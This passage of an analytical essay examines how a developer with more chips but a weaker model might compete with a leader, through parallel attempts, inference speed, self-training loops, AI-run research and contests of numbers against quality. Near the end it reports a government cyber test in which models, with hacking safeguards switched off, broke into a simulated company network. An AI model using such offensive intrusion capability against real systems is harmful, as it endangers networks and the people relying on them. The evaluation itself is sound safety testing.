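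Parallel attempts add much less delay, although comparing all the answers means waiting for the slowest attempt and then choosing one. If one run in a hundred gets stuck for an hour, a batch of a hundred runs has a 63% chance of including at least one stuck run. But with a quick and reliable check, the follower can stop as soon as any attempt passes, so extra attempts save time. If each attempt takes ten minutes and succeeds 10% of the time, one instance trying repeatedly needs 100 minutes on average, while ten instances working at once have a 65% chance of success within ten minutes.

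### Why speed uses so many chips

It is also possible to make a single run faster, but this quickly becomes expensive. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. For a model on one chip, the time per token is whichever of these is larger:

pN / B (reading) or 2Nb / C (arithmetic)

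Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b is the number of requests it serves at once.

The reading time doesn't depend on b, because the chip can read the weights once and use them to write a token for every request. Providers therefore process many requests together, or "batch" them. On Nvidia's H100 chip, with two bytes per weight, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading only above about 300 requests. So a chip serving one request completes it no faster than a chip serving 300 would, and produces a three-hundredth as many tokens in total.

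Spreading the model over several chips makes it faster, since each chip reads only some of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results several times in each layer, and these exchanges take longer as chips are added. In a simple version of Erdil's calculation, a model with 8 billion weights generates about 200 tokens a second on one H100 and reaches its maximum of 966 on 11 chips. With 44 chips connected in the same way, it would slow to about 640.

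A more detailed version shows how much output a provider gives up for speed. With an economical arrangement, eight H100s can serve Llama 3.1 405B to 58 users at once, at 61 tokens a second each. Reaching the model's top speed of 122 tokens a second takes 48 chips serving a single user. Doubling the speed therefore cuts the output per chip by a factor of about 170. This is an extreme case, and providers can choose a speed in between.

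Extra computation can also speed up generation through speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. The method doesn't change the quality of the output, and Erdil finds that it can roughly halve the time per token at the same cost.

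None of this lets a follower with ten times as many chips run one instance ten times as fast. Better hardware helps, but less than one might expect. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips has raised the speed at a given cost by about 25%. Groq's specialised chips can read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, but served models only two to three times as fast.

Customers can now pay for some of this speed. Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At that speed, a million output tokens would take a little over an hour instead of 2.7 hours and cost $80 instead of $40. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) announced that the chip company Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for selected customers,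 which would produce a million tokens in 22 minutes. A leader with a modest number of these chips could therefore run its model faster than a follower with a huge stock of ordinary ones.

### When to stop thinking

More thinking raises the chance of a good answer, but delay may make the answer less valuable. It is worth continuing as long as another minute raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than it lowers the value of succeeding. If s(t) is the chance of success after t minutes and v(t) is the value of the prize by then, the expected gain is s(t) × v(t). It is highest when

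s′(t) / s(t) = −v′(t) / v(t)

METR describes a more general version, in which an agent's user picks the budget of money, tokens or time that best balances the result against the resources used.

Suppose the chance of success after t minutes is 0.2 + 0.2 × log10(t), so that it rises by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in time. If the prize loses half its value every 30 minutes, the best time to stop is after about 9.5 minutes, when another minute would raise the chance of success by about 2.3% of its current level and lower the prize by the same percentage. If the prize halves every 3 minutes, the best time to stop is after about 1.6 minutes.

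| Minutes of thinking | Chance of success | Expected share of the prize if it halves every 30 minutes | Expected share if it halves every 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 1.6 | 24% | 23% | 17% |
| 9.5 | 40% | 32% | 4% |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | less than 0.1% |

A follower that can catch up only by running longer does badly under time limits. In AISI's hacking tests, a weaker model needed about six times as many tokens to match the best models. If both generate tokens at the same speed, a task that takes the leader 10 minutes would take such a follower an hour. A prize that halves in value every 30 minutes would have 79% of its value left when the leader finished and 25% when the follower did.

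Parallel attempts are much more useful. Suppose the prize halves every 3 minutes and the follower's chance of success is half the leader's at any given time. If the follower runs ten independent instances and its answers can be checked instantly and perfectly, it wins about 52% of the prize on average by stopping after about a minute. The leader wins 17% on average with one instance, or about 72% with ten.

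The rule assumes that the reward shrinks smoothly with delay. With a fixed deadline, an agent does best to use nearly all the available time. In a winner-take-all race, the right time to stop depends on when the rival is likely to finish. An agent should also know its time limit in advance because, as METR points out, the best strategy for a day's work may differ from the best one for a week's.

### Experiments with a running clock

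Most tests of AI agents pause the environment while the model thinks. Several recent experiments let the environment keep changing, and their results depend heavily on how fast it changes.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights on simulated share trading and the video game *Street Fighter*. It also made the models faster by storing some of their weights less precisely. In the trading test, faster models got better prices, but the largest model still made the highest daily return, 26.5% with a response time of 0.71 seconds. A model half its size lost 3.3% at 0.62 seconds, and a less precise version of that smaller model lost 12.9% at 0.39 seconds. Trading faster helped only if the decisions were good. These returns are unrealistic, since the simulation used one day of prices for two shares and a simple rule for rewarding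 speed.

In *Street Fighter*, a model with 3 billion weights did best. It responded in 0.195 seconds and beat both a slower model with 7 billion weights and a faster one with 1.5 billion. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 0.2 seconds didn't help.

Long reasoning can seriously handicap even a more capable model when the task continues while it reasons. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

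But being fast isn't always enough. In *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models controlled characters in a shooting game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 0.87 when the game waited for every player to 0.34 when it advanced every 40 milliseconds. Gemini took more than three seconds to respond, but it still easily beat two small models that scored 0.07 and typically responded in less than a tenth of a second. The small models made such poor decisions that their speed hardly helped.

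More elaborate ways of using inference lost their value in the same game when time was short. Having one copy of Gemini control the whole team improved teamwork when the game waited for responses. But it also raised the response time by about half, and at 40 milliseconds it brought little or no benefit. Adding memory and several steps of reasoning also helped Gemini when the game waited, but made it play worse at 40 milliseconds.

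### Late answers and wrong answers

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) separates the harm done by delay from the harm done by bad judgement. Its tests imitate software that keeps acting on a model's latest decision until a new one arrives. For example, a call centre has to pause its recording while a customer reads out card details. Lin and Wang measured the share of time that the current decision was right, averaged over situations that updated at intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

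| Model | Typical response time | Right answers, ignoring delay | Share of time with the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 2.4 seconds | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 2.1 seconds | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 1.4 seconds | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 1.3 seconds | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 0.2 seconds | 62.4% | 58.5% |

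Nearly all of Astra's errors were decisions that had been right when it started thinking. A model that always answers correctly but takes L seconds is still wrong for about L seconds each time the right answer changes. If the answer changes every ten seconds, a model with a delay of 2.4 seconds can be right at most 76% of the time. Most of Jev's errors were wrong decisions rather than late ones, so making it faster would hardly help.

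The ranking reversed when updates slowed to one every eight seconds. Astra then had the right decision in force 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%. So a follower with a small, fast model can beat a leader with a slow one only if the situation changes quickly and the small model's judgement is good enough.

A follower can also run a fast model and a slow one together. In Wen, Ye and colleagues' *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), one DeepSeek model planned at length while another chose each move and could read the unfinished plan. When the time allowed for each move was cut to an eighth of its original length, the pair's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the score of a planner working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05. Cutting the planner's reasoning short did not work, because the planner then usually produced no useful move.

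The best system in Lin and Wang's tests was also a pair, in which Astra corrected a faster model. It had the right decision 69.5% of the time. But models have to be combined carefully. When updates came every second, letting a slower GPT model overwrite Jev's newer decisions cut the score from 56.7% to 49.4%.

### A better model may also be faster

The time a run takes depends on how many tokens the model writes and how fast it writes them. Erdil's rule of thumb is that, for models that use all their weights for each token, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights therefore takes about 3.2 times as long per token, but it still finishes before the smaller model if it needs less than about a third as many tokens.

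This also limits how much a follower gains from using a small model. With the same inference compute, a model 14 times smaller can write 14 times as many tokens in total, but a single run is only about 3.7 times as fast. The follower can get the rest of the advantage only by doing work in parallel.

Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. In the Epoch AI comparison described earlier, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on difficult mathematics with about an eighth of the tokens. If both models generated tokens at the same speed, o4-mini would need more than eight hours in a single run to match one hour of GPT-5.2's work. A leader can also train a small, fast model to imitate its best one, so a follower can't count on being the only side with quick responses.

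### How much time do real contests allow?

The table shows how many tokens one instance could write in the time available, at 100 tokens a second.

| Situation | Time available | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for an outdated price on a stock exchange | 5 to 10 millionths of a second | 0 |
| A drone covering its last kilometre at 150 km/h | 24 seconds | 2,400 |
| An intercontinental missile in flight | About 30 minutes | 180,000 |
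| A criminal intruder moving to a second computer, on average in 2024 | 48 minutes | 288,000 |
| US deliberations in the Cuban missile crisis before the blockade was announced | 6 days | 52 million |

The figure for stock exchanges comes from Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's study of trading in London, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Even at 750 tokens a second, a language model would need more than a hundred times that long to write a single token. It can help only by designing or adjusting the much simpler program that places the orders. Trades that depend on understanding a news story or a company's accounts leave more time, so a better model may be worth a short delay, as in Kang and colleagues' simulation.

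In air defence, a system has to identify a target, choose a weapon and aim within seconds or minutes. Long reasoning about each drone is impractical, and the system can rarely try several answers and keep the best. Extra chips can help with a large attack, because separate copies of the model can track separate drones. But if the model can't tell a drone from a bird in time, running more copies won't solve that problem.

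Cyber defence leaves more room for added inference. The 48 minutes in the table comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which also reported that the fastest intruder needed only 51 seconds. A defender could have a thousand instances examine a thousand computers at once, so a follower's extra chips are useful. Working out what the intruder is trying to do may require one long investigation, where a better model has the advantage. If a false alarm does little damage, an automatic system can disconnect a suspicious computer immediately and leave the longer analysis for later.

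A crisis between governments can require some decisions within minutes and allow days for others. After a warning of a missile attack, leaders would have less than the missiles' half-hour flight time to decide, and they would need some of that time to confirm the warning. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers spent six days discussing how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI system could explore thousands of options in that time. Its users would probably be limited more by how much they could read and what they knew about the other side than by the model's speed.

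### Thinking before the contest starts

If participants can prepare for a contest, months of thought can help them even when the contest itself lasts seconds. The side with the weaker model can use long runs and many attempts beforehand to produce something that works quickly, such as a program, a set of rules or a trained model.

For the shooting game, Wang and colleagues wrote fixed rules for controlling a character, which took almost no time to run. When the game waited for every player, Gemini scored 0.93 on the single-player level and the rules scored 0.37. When the game advanced every 40 milliseconds, Gemini scored 0.16 and the rules still scored 0.37.

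AI systems can do this kind of preparation themselves. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test better moves in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, although GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the live games. The process cost about $24. In a one-round comparison, the instructions raised the score to 19.4 when GPT-6.1-sol had tested moves in paused games before writing them, but brought no improvement when it had not.

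A follower with plenty of compute can make good use of time to prepare, because it can run many instances on different situations at once and check their ideas in a simulator. In cybersecurity, a defender can find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, and an attacker can spend weeks developing a method that takes seconds to use. An air force can test tactics against millions of simulated drone attacks. In each case, the follower can trade inference for model quality at the usual exchange rates until the contest begins.

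The advantage of preparing shrinks if the real situation differs from the ones the model prepared for. Pan and colleagues could save a game and replay it from any point, which is impossible in a war or a financial crisis. They also wrote separate instructions for each type of game and did not test them on new games. Even in the same games, instructions written for Jev didn't always suit other models. One model's *Tetris* score fell from 33 to 24 when it used them. An opponent can also change tactics to make the preparation useless, and the side with the better fast model is then more likely to find a good response in time.

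## Using extra inference to train a better model

A follower with time to prepare can also use its extra inference to improve the model itself. It runs the model at great length on many problems, keeps the answers that pass a check and trains the model on them. If this works, the new model can solve some problems in one attempt that used to take many. The follower can then repeat the process with the new model.

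This takes less compute than making extra attempts at each task only if there are enough tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower makes 64 attempts at each of a million practice problems and keeps 10 million answers. Training on an answer takes about three times as much compute as writing it, so the whole round uses the same compute as 94 million attempts. If the new model does in one attempt what used to take ten, it saves nine attempts per task and makes up for the compute used in the round after about 10 million tasks. Training therefore suits a company with millions of customers, but a government with a hundred urgent problems would do better to use the compute on those problems directly, unless it needs the answers very quickly.

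### From Go to reasoning models

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way, starting from a network with random weights. In each round, two copies of the program played 25,000 games against each other, using search to choose their moves. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network made the search better in the next round. Ord estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds in 40 days.

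By the end, the network had learned a great deal from the search and had a rating of 3,055 on its own, but adding search still raised the rating to 5,185. In 2017 Thomas Anthony and colleagues independently developed a similar method for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. The "expert" is the network with search, and the network alone is an apprentice that learns to imitate it.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a version for language models in 2022. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those with the wrong final answer, and the model trains on the rest. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models such as o1 is closely related, but it also trains the model to make failed attempts less likely.

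Developers can also use data from one model's long runs to train its successor. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1. Generating this data is inference, so a lagging developer could do it on older or scattered chips and send the data to the site where it trains the new model.

### Training data from a weaker model

In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weaker model could write better training data than a stronger one using the same amount of computation. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights. The smaller one takes about a third of the computation per token, so it wrote three solutions to each competition mathematics problem for every one by the larger model. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained three models on each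 set of data and tested them on new problems.

They then repeated the comparison with two stronger models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had not published the sizes of these models, so the researchers matched them by price. Flash cost $0.30 per million tokens and Pro cost $10.50, so the same budget covered 35 solutions by Flash for each one by Pro. The table shows each model's relative gain in accuracy from training on the weaker model's data instead of the stronger one's.

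| Model trained | Gemma 9B data (3 solutions against 1) | Gemma 9B data (30 against 10) | Flash data (35 against 1) | Flash data at a seventh of the cost (5 against 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +6.0% | +5.8% | +31.6% | +19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +3.8% | +2.0% | +14.4% | +9.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +5.8% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +5.7% |

The weaker model's data was better in every case. Even the 27-billion-weight model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The advantage came from the number of solutions, because the stronger model's data was better when both models wrote the same number. Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once in 35 attempts at each, while Pro solved 61% with one attempt at each. The smaller Gemma model's advantage was larger with 500 practice problems than with 7,500, which is encouraging for a follower with few problems that it can check.

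The gains from using the weaker Gemma model's data are small, about 1 to 2.5 percentage points. In a similar experiment with two Llama models, all three comparisons favoured the weaker model's data, but by only 8 or 9 problems out of 500, so any one of these differences could be chance. The Gemini comparison shows larger gains, but Pro had only one attempt per problem, and a 35-fold difference in price may not mean a 35-fold difference in computation. Results for programming were mixed. When the weaker Gemma model wrote 30 programs per problem and the stronger one wrote 10, they solved similar shares of the practice problems, and Gemma 7B learned more from the stronger model's programs.

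Later work suggests that training on a stronger model's data has a benefit that this experiment could not detect. Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy with one attempt, or with a vote among up to 16, but did not measure coverage. Yue and colleagues found that coverage rose when a model was distilled from a stronger one. A follower may therefore get more practice material per dollar from its own cheap model, but learn more new methods from a stronger one, if it can get access.

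### How mistakes get into the model

A check that accepts wrong answers puts them into the training data. By the formula given earlier, if a model is right 5% of the time and the check passes 5% of wrong answers, only 51% of the accepted answers are right. Suppose that training makes the model produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones. What happens in the next round depends on why the check fails:

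- If the check makes random errors, it catches most of the remaining wrong answers the second time, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 95%.
- If the check always misses the same mistakes, everything the new model writes passes. The share stays at 51%, however many rounds follow.

A test suite that never tries decimals has the second problem, and so do AI judges that all miss the same kind of error. More compute doesn't help until someone improves the check.

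A solution can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Bansal and colleagues read samples of the mathematics solutions and found such cases 7 percentage points more often in the smaller Gemma model's data. The models trained on that data still reasoned about as soundly as the others.

Wrong answers mattered more in another test, in which the researchers pretended not to have the answer key. More than 65% of the Gemma models' solutions were wrong, as were about 25% of those left after a language model discarded the ones it judged incorrect. The stronger Gemma model's data was slightly better than the weaker one's, with or without this filtering. Flash's data was still better than Pro's. But without filtering, two of the three models learned more from 5 Flash solutions per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers.

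### Problems with no successes, and work with no check

The loop also needs some successes to start from, which is one reason this kind of training may mostly make a model better at what it could already sometimes do. A follower with plenty of compute can reduce this problem by making more attempts. If its model succeeds 1% of the time, eight attempts will usually all fail, but 500 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. Extra compute therefore lets a follower train on harder problems, but not on problems its model cannot solve at all.

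AlphaGo Zero had less trouble with this because every game has a winner, so even a random network gets a signal from playing itself. Its opponent also improved at the same rate. A language model working on unsolved physics problems has neither advantage.

For work without an exact check, Ord suggests that a developer could have a model write many essays, edit them intensively and judge them for originality, insight and accuracy, then train a new model on the best. The developer could use the same kind of judgement to filter out poor human-written documents. But the new model can learn the judge's tastes as well as its good judgement. Bansal and colleagues trained models to follow instructions without checking the answers in the training data, and Gemma 2 9B did 12.8% better in relative terms when trained on Flash's responses than on Pro's. However, their test mostly covers instructions that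 a program can verify, such as a required length or format, so the result is weak evidence about strategy or scientific judgement.

### Why the effects are harder to predict

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which a developer uses to answer a request, from inference during training, which the developer uses to make the next model better. Extra inference at deployment has fairly predictable effects, and the user pays for it on every task. With inference during training, the developer pays once to improve every later copy, but nobody knows in advance how large the improvement will be.

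The loop might only supply better text for ordinary pre-training, or repeated rounds might carry a language model far beyond its starting level, as they did in Go, with each round taking much less time than a new pre-training run. Ord lists several ways this could fail: the gains might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model, the engineering might take years, or the method might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Ord wrote in 2025 that no developer had yet visibly repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with a language model. xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, but Ord wrote that this did not seem to have made the model much better.

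A follower that uses its chips for extra attempts at deployment gets a modest gain, which it can measure in a small trial. Using the same chips for training is riskier, because the gain might be much larger or very small.

### AI systems as researchers

A follower could also use thousands of instances as AI researchers to look for better algorithms, fix training software and run experiments. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some observers expect this kind of automation to speed up progress rapidly, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

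OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. But people still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

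According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. Many copies of such a system would be very useful for some parts of research, but people would still have to do the others.

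Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts within two months. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Argon's unusually good results to more compute and organisational investment.

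In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains and faster releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He had also said that agents now control some of the company's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The company did not disclose how much of the budget they control.

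Both accounts could be true. AI may do much of the work on each new model without raising the rate of progress, if further gains are getting harder to find. The October finding is better evidence about the rate of progress because it is based on measurements, but it may already be out of date.

AI agents still seem to be weak at finding new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This early result comes from a single method, but it suggests that extra compute does not easily make up for a lack of good ideas.

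### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, because testing means training and running models. If agents produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them, adding agents achieves little. OpenAI lists compute as one limit on its progress and expects this limit to matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, researchers readily found other uses for the chips. The number assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week, but greater use for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

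This bottleneck could help a compute-rich follower. Suppose that research progress is proportional to

W^a × E^(1 − a)

where W is the amount of research work that agents do, E is the computation used for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much progress depends on the agents' work. Both sides have to divide their chips between agents and experiments. If the leader's model does q times as much research work per chip, the follower needs q^a times as many chips to progress at the same rate.

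If q is 10, the follower needs twice the leader's chips when progress depends mainly on experiments (a = 0.3) and 6.3 times as many when it depends mainly on the agents' work (a = 0.8). The true value of a is uncertain and probably varies between research projects.

The formula assumes that both sides choose equally useful experiments, but a better model may avoid experiments that are unlikely to work. If the leader learns twice as much from each unit of compute it uses for experiments, the follower in the first example needs about 3.2 times the leader's chips instead of twice as many. Some experiments also take weeks and depend on the results of earlier ones, so a follower can't always finish sooner by using more chips. More chips for testing also won't help if the follower's model never generates the important idea.

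### The leader can run the same loop

The leader starts the loop with a better model, so it gets more training data from the same number of attempts. If the leader's model solves a practice problem ten times as often as the follower's, the follower can collect as many successes by making ten times as many attempts. But the follower gets no successes on problems that only the leader's model can solve.

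The follower is more likely to catch up if there is a ceiling on performance. AlphaGo Zero eventually stopped improving, so a rival that started later could have reached a similar level. On work where each improvement opens up harder problems, the leader can keep improving, and the follower has to complete its training rounds faster or gain more from each one to catch up.

The follower may not be able to tell which of these is happening. As Ord points out, a company could use inference during training to make its best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. A follower that compares its model only with the leader's public ones could believe it has caught up while the leader uses a much better model internally.

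## Which contests reward numbers and which reward the best model

Even if training never closes the gap, a follower can win some contests by using more copies. Except in contests decided by speed, the value of extra copies depends mainly on how separate efforts combine into one result. A thousand adequate translators get through more documents than ten excellent ones, but a thousand adequate chess players can't beat a grandmaster by pooling their skill.

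### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways individual contributions can combine into a benefit that a whole community shares. Usually the benefit depends on the total of all contributions. Sometimes it depends only on the best one, typically because there is a single prize and anyone's effort might win it. Sometimes it depends only on the worst one, because each person is responsible for one link of a chain. The work of AI instances combines in the same ways.

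When total output decides the contest, as in translating documents, a follower with ten times as many instances as the leader wins if each instance does more than a tenth as much usable work as one of the leader's.

When only the best attempt counts, running ten times as many instances as the leader gives ten times as many chances, but this helps less if the leader already makes many attempts. In the bell-curve model used earlier for teams, a tenfold advantage in numbers makes up for a gap of 1.54 standard deviations when the leader makes one attempt, but only 0.73 when the leader makes 100.

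When the result depends on the weakest effort, small differences in reliability can have large effects. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts that must all work. If the leader's instances get one part in 1,000 wrong, the whole program works 37% of the time. If the follower's instances get one in 100 wrong, it works 0.004% of the time, and dividing the parts among more instances doesn't change that. But the follower can have another instance redo any part that fails a test. If the tests are reliable and the retries are independent, the chance that a part stays broken falls to one in 10,000, and the whole program works 90% of the time. This takes only about 1% more work, not counting the tests. The follower can't do this when nobody can test the parts separately.

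Hirshleifer's categories leave out head-to-head contests, such as chess matches and lawsuits, in which only relative skill counts. Ten copies of the weaker player can study different moves, but they still have to agree on one. Playing more games helps the weaker player only if a single win is enough, and it can hurt if the match goes to whoever wins the most games. A chess player rated 200 points below an opponent wins about 24% of games, ignoring draws, but only about 3% of best-of-eleven matches.

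### Lanchester's laws

Military planners have a classic model of numbers against quality. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how a battle develops when every unit can aim at any unit on the other side. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides, and let α and β be the number of enemy units that each of them destroys per minute. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

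It follows that αA² − βB² stays the same throughout the battle, so side A wins if αA² is larger than βB² at the start. Under this square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its number of units, because a larger force destroys the enemy faster and also takes longer to destroy. A force whose units are half as effective needs only √2, or about 1.4, times as many to match the enemy.

Lanchester's linear law covers battles in which units fight one-on-one or fire into an area without aiming. Extra units have to wait their turn in one-on-one fighting, and under unaimed fire they give the enemy more to hit. A force whose units are half as effective therefore needs twice as many to match its opponent.

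The last column of this table shows how many independent attempts the follower needs to match one attempt by the leader on a task the leader completes 10% of the time. "Effectiveness" means the success rate per attempt.

| Follower's effectiveness relative to the leader's | Units needed under the square law | Units needed under the linear law | Attempts needed at a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1.4 times as many | 2 times as many | About 2 |
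| A tenth | 3.2 times as many | 10 times as many | About 10 |
| A hundredth | 10 times as many | 100 times as many | About 105 |

Repeated attempts at a reasoning task therefore follow something close to the linear law at best. The square law assumes that every unit does some damage and that the damage adds up, but failed attempts at a proof don't combine into a correct one. It also assumes that destroying enemy guns reduces the enemy's fire, but the follower's attempts don't weaken the leader's model. On the hardest tasks, the follower's success rate may be zero rather than a fixed fraction of the leader's.

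The square law is more relevant to cheap autonomous weapons, since each one can do some damage. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* names quantity versus quality as one of the basic contests that AI could change. ScienceBlog's *Next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example from RAND's analysis in which 950 cheap drones defeat individually better ones, based on a model from the First World War, presumably Lanchester's. Under the square law, 950 drones would beat 100 better ones even if each were only about a ninetieth as effective.

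This advantage holds only if the drones can reach the enemy and fire together. A weapon that disables everything in an area would destroy more drones when there were more of them, which moves the battle towards the linear law. Even with a large stock of data-centre chips, the follower would still need factories to build the drones and a model small enough to run on board.

### Messages, software, science and negotiation

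Reading intercepted messages looks like an ideal job for many copies of a weaker model. Suppose, with invented figures, that both sides intercept 10 million messages a day, of which 1,000 matter. The leader has only enough chips to read a million, chosen at random. Its model finds 95% of the important messages it reads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The follower can read all 10 million, but its model finds only 80% of the important ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The follower therefore finds 800 important messages a day, compared with the leader's 95.

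But the follower's 800 important messages come with about 100,000 false alarms. If each side's analysts can read 2,000 messages a day, the follower's analysts see about 16 of the important ones, while the leader's see all 95. The follower can run its model again on the flagged messages, which takes only about 1% more computation. If the errors in the second pass are independent of those in the first, 640 important messages and about 1,000 false alarms remain, few enough for the analysts to read. If the model repeats its mistakes, the second pass hardly helps. The weaker model may also fail on a message in an unfamiliar code, however many times it is run.

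Total effort also matters in routine software, because companies need thousands of small programs and repairs, and tests catch many of the mistakes. But extra effort helps only while there is more useful work to do. If the leader can already write all the software it wants, the follower gains little from being able to write ten times as much.

When instances search code for flaws, they can divide the files among themselves, and each flaw they find is useful on its own. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic test on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, while a team that shared information found 266 with 27 million. The team used more tokens, but it also found three times as many flaws per token.

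Johnson also reports that, in tests by the security company XBOW, GPT-5 missed 40% of flaws and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. If GPT-5's misses were random, three runs combined would miss only about 6%. The value of those extra runs depends on who is searching. An attacker may need only one flaw, so one successful run can be enough. A defender has to find every flaw that an attacker might use, so a single type of flaw that its model always misses can make the rest of the search useless.

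A scientific discovery also needs only one success. If a computer can check the results, running more instances raises the chance of success, but if only a laboratory can check them, that chance is limited by the number of experiments. Suppose each side can test 100 candidate drugs, and 5% of the leader's candidates work but only 1% of the follower's do. The leader has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and the follower has a 63% chance. With ten times the instances, the follower can propose ten times as many candidates, but this helps only if its model can tell which ones are most promising.

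When the follower negotiates with the leader, it can use extra instances to study the leader and rehearse. But it can't reliably test an offer before making it, and it can't hold more negotiations with the leader unless the leader agrees. Extra instances help more in negotiations with third parties. A company that negotiates 10,000 supply contracts on mediocre terms may save more than one that negotiates 1,000 on excellent terms.

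### The Zero Energy test

Breaking into a well-protected network is another contest in which one success may be enough, but a weaker model may never get in. The clearest example comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended earlier test network, and lacks that network's deliberately planted way in.

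GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

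Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the conditions were easier than those of a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no login details or internet access. The network was smaller than most companies', which meant less to navigate but also fewer possible ways in.

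Extra compute could make up most of the difference between the two Astra models. The older one succeeded just as reliably but cost about 2.6 times as much and took 2.8 times as long. Running several copies at once and stopping at the first success could shorten the wait. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time.

### Would more attempts have helped GPT-5.6 Sol?

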